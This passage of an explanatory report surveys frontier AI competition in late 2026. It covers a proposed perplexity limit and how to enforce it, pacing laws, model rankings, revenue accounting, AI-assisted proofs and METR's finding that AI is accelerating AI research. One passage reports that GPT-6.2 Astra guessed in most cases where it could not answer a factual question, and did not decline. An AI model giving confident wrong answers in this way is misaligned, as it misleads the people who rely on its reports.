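A developer can measure perplexity throughout training, so it would know when it was nearing a limit and could stop in time. Most tests of dangerous abilities are run only once the model exists. But only the developer has the base model, which it may never release, so outsiders would have to trust its figures or check them inside the company.

By October, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which might do the checking. According to 龙, it would support independent evaluators inside the companies and set rules for reporting incidents. The founders hoped to open it by early 2027 but disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. This dispute would matter a great deal under a perplexity limit, because an authority that couldn't run the test would have to rely on others to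 check compliance.

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. The same account reports that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety research for improperly sharing information with outside organisations, and that the dismissals made some colleagues doubt the company's commitment to safety. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but the case shows why a checking scheme needs rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

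Under the November proposal, a company would pay no penalty for a breach. If crossing the limit would earn a company an extra $10 billion and inspectors had a one-in-four chance of noticing, only a penalty of more than $40 billion would deter a company that cares only about money. Expulsion from a voluntary body would cost it far less. Governments could set fines that large, and their involvement would also reduce the antitrust risk of companies agreeing on limits among themselves.

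The level of the limit would determine which companies gained. If it were set at the leader's current score, the leader would have to stop while the others caught up, and the companies would end up with roughly equal base models. They would then compete on post-training, computing power and customers, which favours OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over smaller companies. Newcomers could develop freely up to the limit, so the limit would hurt them less than expensive compulsory tests would. The exception is Safe Superintelligence, which originally planned to sell nothing until it was far ahead of everyone else.

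In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. A small lead would do no harm while the limit held, because no company could win by cutting safety to exceed it. If the limit then failed, or rose for everyone on the same day, the race would resume with all the companies level. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce what a company could gain by reaching each new limit first.

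Outsiders can't tell which company a limit would stop first, because OpenAI is the only leading developer known to have published such scores. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. OpenAI's willingness to help competitors in this way makes the proposal more credible, but doesn't show that it would accept a limit that stopped it before its rivals.

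### The responses

METR's Ajeya Cotra was glad that OpenAI had published its scores and called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked the company for sharing "more than Anthropic did". Mowshowitz, who thinks the measure misses at least half of what matters, asked Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, even if at first each company's scores could be compared only with those of its own earlier models. Davidmanheim wanted all training to stop until developers had agreed on rules.

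Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, but it has not named a specific alternative measure, according to Mowshowitz. Nathan Calvin suspected that the passages Anthropic had redacted from METR's report on the company contained comparable scores for Anthropic's models, though he said he had no inside knowledge.

On the day of OpenAI's post, Amodei published a second essay on pacing, in which he called for a law rather than an agreement. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research. Amodei still opposes a complete pause.

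Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait immediately and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. These steps are modest but definite, and OpenAI's post contained nothing comparable. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not object.

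Waiting would delay superintelligence by less than it might appear. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14 days delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two. The delays are short because research would continue during the wait with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse.

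*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his ideas for legislation met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Anthropic had already sent members of Congress a draft bill that, according to 龙, would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This threshold is based on the harm the public fears, while perplexity is only a distant proxy for that harm. But officials would have to estimate the harm before it happened, and the developer would dispute their estimate. A law could use perplexity to decide which models to examine closely and the likely harm to decide which ones to stop.

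Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk had not publicly accepted a perplexity limit by early December. But Google was helping to set up the standards authority, and Hassabis had long favoured international cooperation. Zuckerberg, like Nvidia's Huang, argued in October that the kind of rules Anthropic wanted would burden new developers and lead to regulatory capture. That objection is weaker against a limit that only the most advanced models would reach. Musk had endorsed a slower pace in September, and a limit near the level of the leading models would barely restrict him while Grok was behind them.

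Altman's preferred outcome also depends on governments. In September he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. If countries agreed to a limit based on perplexity, outsiders could check some Chinese models without entering the country, because China's leading developers release many of their models with open weights. When a release includes the base model, anyone can download it and measure its perplexity, as Ivanov did. Inspectors would need the companies' permission to test the best American models. But a developer in either country could build a model that broke the limit and use it for its own research without releasing it.

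## Who leads at the end of 2026 and how each side shows it

As of early December 2026, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on a widely used independent index, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, ran the largest AI data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic had each used their models to settle famous problems in mathematics. A limit on superintelligence like the one OpenAI proposed in November would stop the most advanced company first, but which company that is depends on the measure.

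| Developer | Independent model ranking | Computing capacity | Revenue | The autumn's three major proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (Claude Fable 5.2, 65 points) | Rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX | Two profitable quarters by September; counts sales through partners in full | Riemann hypothesis |
| OpenAI | 2nd (GPT-6.2 Astra, about 62) | Mostly rents; plans about 18 gigawatts | About $50 billion a year, or $70 billion counted Anthropic's way | Yang–Mills existence, local smoothing |
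| Google DeepMind | 3rd (Gemini 4 Neon, 61) | Google's own data centres and processors | Google earns most of its money elsewhere | None |
| xAI | Below 6th in late October | SpaceX owns the largest operating site, at 946 megawatts | $818 million in the first quarter, including X | None |
| Meta | Below 6th in late October, but 1st on one of nine tests | Its own data centres, none as large as SpaceX's | Meta earns most of its money from advertising | None |

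### The model ranking

The ranking is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every developer's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on 27 October. It has nine tests in four equally weighted groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general). About 60% of the index uses private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the tests.

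First place changed hands twice in the next two weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on 27 October with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), although only selected users could try it. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Voss, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, 2026), scored 65. On 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra took second place, five points above GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

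The gaps are small enough that the choice of tests can decide the order. In October GPT-6 Astra beat Opus 5.5 on both science tests, by 63% to 59% and by 72% to 61%. It would have led the index if science had counted for half of the score instead of a quarter. Google's newest model fell behind GPT-6 Astra when the index did change its tests. On 30 September Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the two models level at 53 points. Four weeks later, on the new version of the index, Google's model scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

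No model led on all nine tests in October. Six models each came first on at least one, including China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on one of the coding tests.

Anthropic's lead is also expensive. An average task takes Fable 5.2 about 44 minutes and costs $26.54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Google's Neon takes 21 minutes, costs $6.44 and scores four points lower. Both models were tested at the highest effort setting, at which a model reasons longest. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and only 35 at its lowest, which cost about a tenth as much, so a company can improve its ranking by spending more on reasoning.

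OpenAI based much of its case on cost. It announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026)). It also called Astra the best model in the world for scientists. Independent results only partly support that claim. Astra came first on a test of research tasks but second to Fable 5.2 on research-level physics. It also has a serious fault for scientific work. When it could not answer a factual question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 11% for Google's Carbon.

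Safeguards also complicate the comparison. When Anthropic launched the Fable series in June, its filters passed some risky requests to a weaker model. OpenAI acknowledged that Fable 5.2's result on Agents' Last Exam leaves out nine tasks that a fallback model handled. Developers get no credit for such filters in a ranking by ability, and may be penalised for them.

Artificial Analysis works closely with some of the companies it ranks. It tested an earlier Fable model for Anthropic before release, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), and in November it helped Google DeepMind launch a benchmark. Early access lets a tester publish results on launch day, but also gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Nothing suggests that this changed any scores. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations but is confident that no other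 metric is a more useful summary.

The biggest gap in any such ranking is unreleased models. OpenAI's perplexity scores, for example, include one that predicts text better than GPT-6.2. A company may hold a model back because it is dangerous, unfinished or too expensive to sell, and rivals have no reliable way to tell how good it is. The index ranks companies by the models they have shown outsiders, so the leader may not have the best model.

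### Google's four models in seven weeks

Until 30 September, Google had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. It then released Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon by 18 November, four models "in just seven weeks", according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Progress was less steady than the number of releases suggests. Carbon scored nine points more than Argon, but Neon scored only one point more than Carbon. Neon's main advantages were that it cost about 17% less per task and was publicly available from the first day, whereas Google had launched Argon and Carbon for selected users only. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost, and the independent results support that claim.

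Neon appeared one day after GPT-6.2 and nine days after Fable 5.2. That could easily be coincidence. If a company's rivals together launch an important model every ten days, about one in five of its own launches will come on the same day as a rival's or the day after. Google may well have moved Neon's date, but the timing is the only evidence. Google's return after seven months is easier to connect with competition, since a company that has fallen behind has a reason to hurry, but that doesn't explain why it chose that day.

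### Musk's admission and Meta's cheap models

In August xAI seemed to have caught up with the leaders. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's best. By late October Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, Google held the sixth, and Grok 4.7 was somewhere below.

On 10 November Musk wrote on X that the next version, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)).

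An admission that hurts the speaker is usually more believable than a boast, and Musk had little to gain by understating Grok. But the model was unfinished, and he said the same day that Grok 4.8 had just entered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from graded results. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that he blamed part of the delay on a rewrite of xAI's software. So his admission was also a forecast that lowered expectations for one model and raised them for the next.

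The deadline for the prediction falls between 10 January and 10 February 2027. Meeting it would not put xAI in front, because four models (Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Neon and Carbon) had already scored higher than Opus 5.5 by 18 November.

In September, Musk thought Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Fable and Grok 5 might surpass everything, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). When a user asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he answered that Grok 5 would be AGI. According to Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026), by 6 December his release window for Grok 4.8 had passed, and xAI had published neither a date nor test results.

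Meta also ranked below sixth overall in late October, but it did better on particular tests. Its Muse Wonder model beat Google's Carbon at long office tasks, and a version called Muse Wonder Full led on a test of reasoning about complex documents. Meta also competes on price, which may matter more to it than first place because it wants to give an assistant to billions of people. In mid-November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no competitor could match in both score and cost. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at a third of the cost.

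### Data centres

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). That is enough to power racks holding about 570,000 Nvidia B200 processors. In 2017, OpenAI had 600 much weaker processors. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest sites has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

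A ranking of single sites leaves out a company's other sites. A developer with ten data centres of 200 megawatts each would have more than twice the power of Colossus 2 but would not appear near the top of the list. The ranking also leaves out who uses the machines. SpaceX sells computing power to Anthropic, so some of the capacity counted for Musk's company helps its competitor.

Even a complete count of processors wouldn't show how a company divides them among customers, training and research. OpenAI has to answer questions from hundreds of millions of people, so a smaller company with half as many processors could have more left for its next model.

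The two rankings are nearly opposite for xAI and Anthropic. SpaceX owns the largest site, but xAI's model ranks below sixth. Anthropic's model ranks first even though the company rents much of its computing power. Computing power matters a great deal, but over months it evidently matters less than how researchers use it.

### How OpenAI's revenue fell from $70 billion to $50 billion

In September the press widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was $70 billion. In October Axios reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that it was about $50 billion. According to Axios' sources, someone had adjusted the $70 billion figure upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

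Partners such as cloud companies sell access to a developer's models and keep part of the money. Suppose customers spend $70 billion a year on OpenAI's models, $45 billion directly and $25 billion through partners, who keep $20 billion. OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion if it counts only what it receives, and $70 billion if it counts everything customers pay. The split between direct and partner sales is invented, but partners must keep $20 billion a year in any split that produces these two totals.

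Accounting rules allow both methods, depending mainly on who controls the service before the customer gets it. If the developer controls it, the developer can report the full price as revenue and the partner's share as a cost. If the partner controls it, the developer reports only its own share as revenue, but its profit is the same either way.

The lower figure, $50 billion, is the better guide to what OpenAI receives. But comparing it with Anthropic's revenue is misleading, because Anthropic's figure includes its partners' share. A fair comparison uses either $70 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic's full figure, or $50 billion and Anthropic's figure without the partners' share. A company that wants to look bigger than its rival has a reason to choose the comparison that favors it, and headlines seldom explain the method.

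OpenAI's growth may be a bigger problem than the correction. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing". Both descriptions may fit, since third-quarter revenue was almost three times as high as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). OpenAI's adjusted operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

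Revenue shows what customers will pay for existing products, but it is a weak measure of research. It is least useful for judging Google and Meta, whose other businesses could fund years of AI work that earns nothing.

### Three proofs in four weeks

On 26 October OpenAI published two mathematical proofs by its models. One proves the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. Mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture until 2025.

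The other proof concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's models proved that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. That half was still open in late November, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026).

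Anthropic responded by solving an entire Millennium problem. On 20 November, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spread among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

Computers checked every step of all three proofs. Alpöge's was in Lean, a language whose software rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. His first version had 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but people only have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that its definitions are the usual ones and that the proof assumes nothing extra. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both results with his own computer checks, described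 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). He also confirmed a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November.

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof also went through human review. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November but criticised how OpenAI had presented it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The criticism affects how impressive the model is, though not whether the theorem is true. Completing a programme that physicists had nearly finished is a smaller achievement than starting from nothing, so a company advertising its model gains when readers overlook the earlier work.

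Lean can't settle such questions, because it checks a proof regardless of who wrote it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the main evidence about the division of labour is Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for Anthropic, but he gives himself more credit than an advertisement for Claude would need to.

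The proofs don't show which company is ahead in mathematics, because each company chose its own problems and announced its successes. A fair comparison would require knowing how many problems each company's models attempted, how much computing power they used and how much help they had. If one company's models solved two problems out of five and another's solved one out of a thousand, the first company's models would be better at mathematics, even if the other's had solved a more famous problem.

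There is also little evidence that rivalry set the dates. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean the next day, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026). OpenAI waited another week before publishing it together with the Yang–Mills result. It may have wanted one large announcement, or time to write up the work. The release dates of the other two proofs are much better documented than their discovery dates, so it is hard to tell whether either company rushed or waited.

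Anthropic's release came 25 days after OpenAI's and three days after GPT-6.2. Alpöge published an enormous version first and a manageable one five days later, so the release may have been rushed. Competition with OpenAI could explain the rush, but so could the desire for credit for a theorem, which normally goes to whoever publishes first. Anthropic had also filed an amended prospectus for its share sale ten days earlier, and a famous result would impress investors even if OpenAI had published nothing. No internal message or insider's account supports one of these motives over the others.

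### METR's assessment and Anthropic's prospectus

The most important question for the race is whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, which Anthropic had given access to internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

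METR's access makes this better evidence than a chief executive's impression, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that publication could accelerate other developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, and withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead. Either way, Anthropic's stated reason is stronger evidence of race pressure than any of the autumn's release dates.

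Five days later, Anthropic addressed the same subject in its amended prospectus (S-1). Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes enough acceleration or expects it. Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

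The two documents seem to conflict, since METR had just reported that progress had already accelerated. They can both be right if the threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace caused by AI, as other parts of Anthropic's policy suggest. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up METR found, models would be improving at twice the old rate with AI and 1.2 times the old rate without it. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7, slightly less than a doubling. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure and perhaps the easiest for AI to improve.

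Anthropic had to choose its words more carefully in the S-1 than in a speech. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in the filing, and they usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors, the executives who sign and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. If an investor pays $100 for a share that is worth $60 when they sue, the claim can be for up to $40, less any part of the fall that the company can prove had another cause.

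Someone who sues over a speech or a post generally has to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. Courts also tend to dismiss vague enthusiasm because no sensible investor would rely on it, so Musk's remark that Grok 5 might surpass everything would be hard to sue over. A statement in an S-1 that Anthropic's models had already doubled the pace of its research would be much easier to test against the company's records.

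This doesn't make every sentence in a filing true. Lawyers prefer statements that are hard to disprove, and an expectation is harder to disprove than an observation. But in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in such a filing can still be misleading if the company doesn't sincerely hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. Anthropic therefore needed real grounds for expecting the acceleration. It also had a reason not to exaggerate what it had already observed.

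OpenAI made a similar disclosure a week later, though in a safety report. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, "High" means roughly that a model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. The next level, "Critical", covers AI that can carry out AI research entirely on its own. Both leading companies thus described their AI as contributing a lot to research but not yet doing all of it.

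### Whether any of this is superintelligence

None of these results amounts to superintelligence in Bostrom's strict sense. The Riemann proof comes closest. The best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so a system that produced most of the proof would be far ahead of them on that problem. But a mathematician guided the system, and mathematics is one field among many.

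The same generation of models is much less impressive elsewhere. One of the coding tests in the Artificial Analysis index measures whether a real program's maintainers would accept a model's change to it. In October the best model passed 46% of the time. Good programmers would fail some of these tasks too, but a system far better than any programmer should not fail more than half. In November, Kelly and colleagues found that the leading models still make mistakes on questions that ordinary people find easy.

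The companies' own disclosures make it unlikely that any of them is hiding a superintelligence, though the public rankings would not reveal a hidden one. A superintelligence could do AI research without human help, which would put it at OpenAI's "Critical" level and far beyond Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI rated its newest public model one level lower, and Anthropic told investors that it had not yet seen its current models accelerate research enough to meet the threshold on that basis alone.
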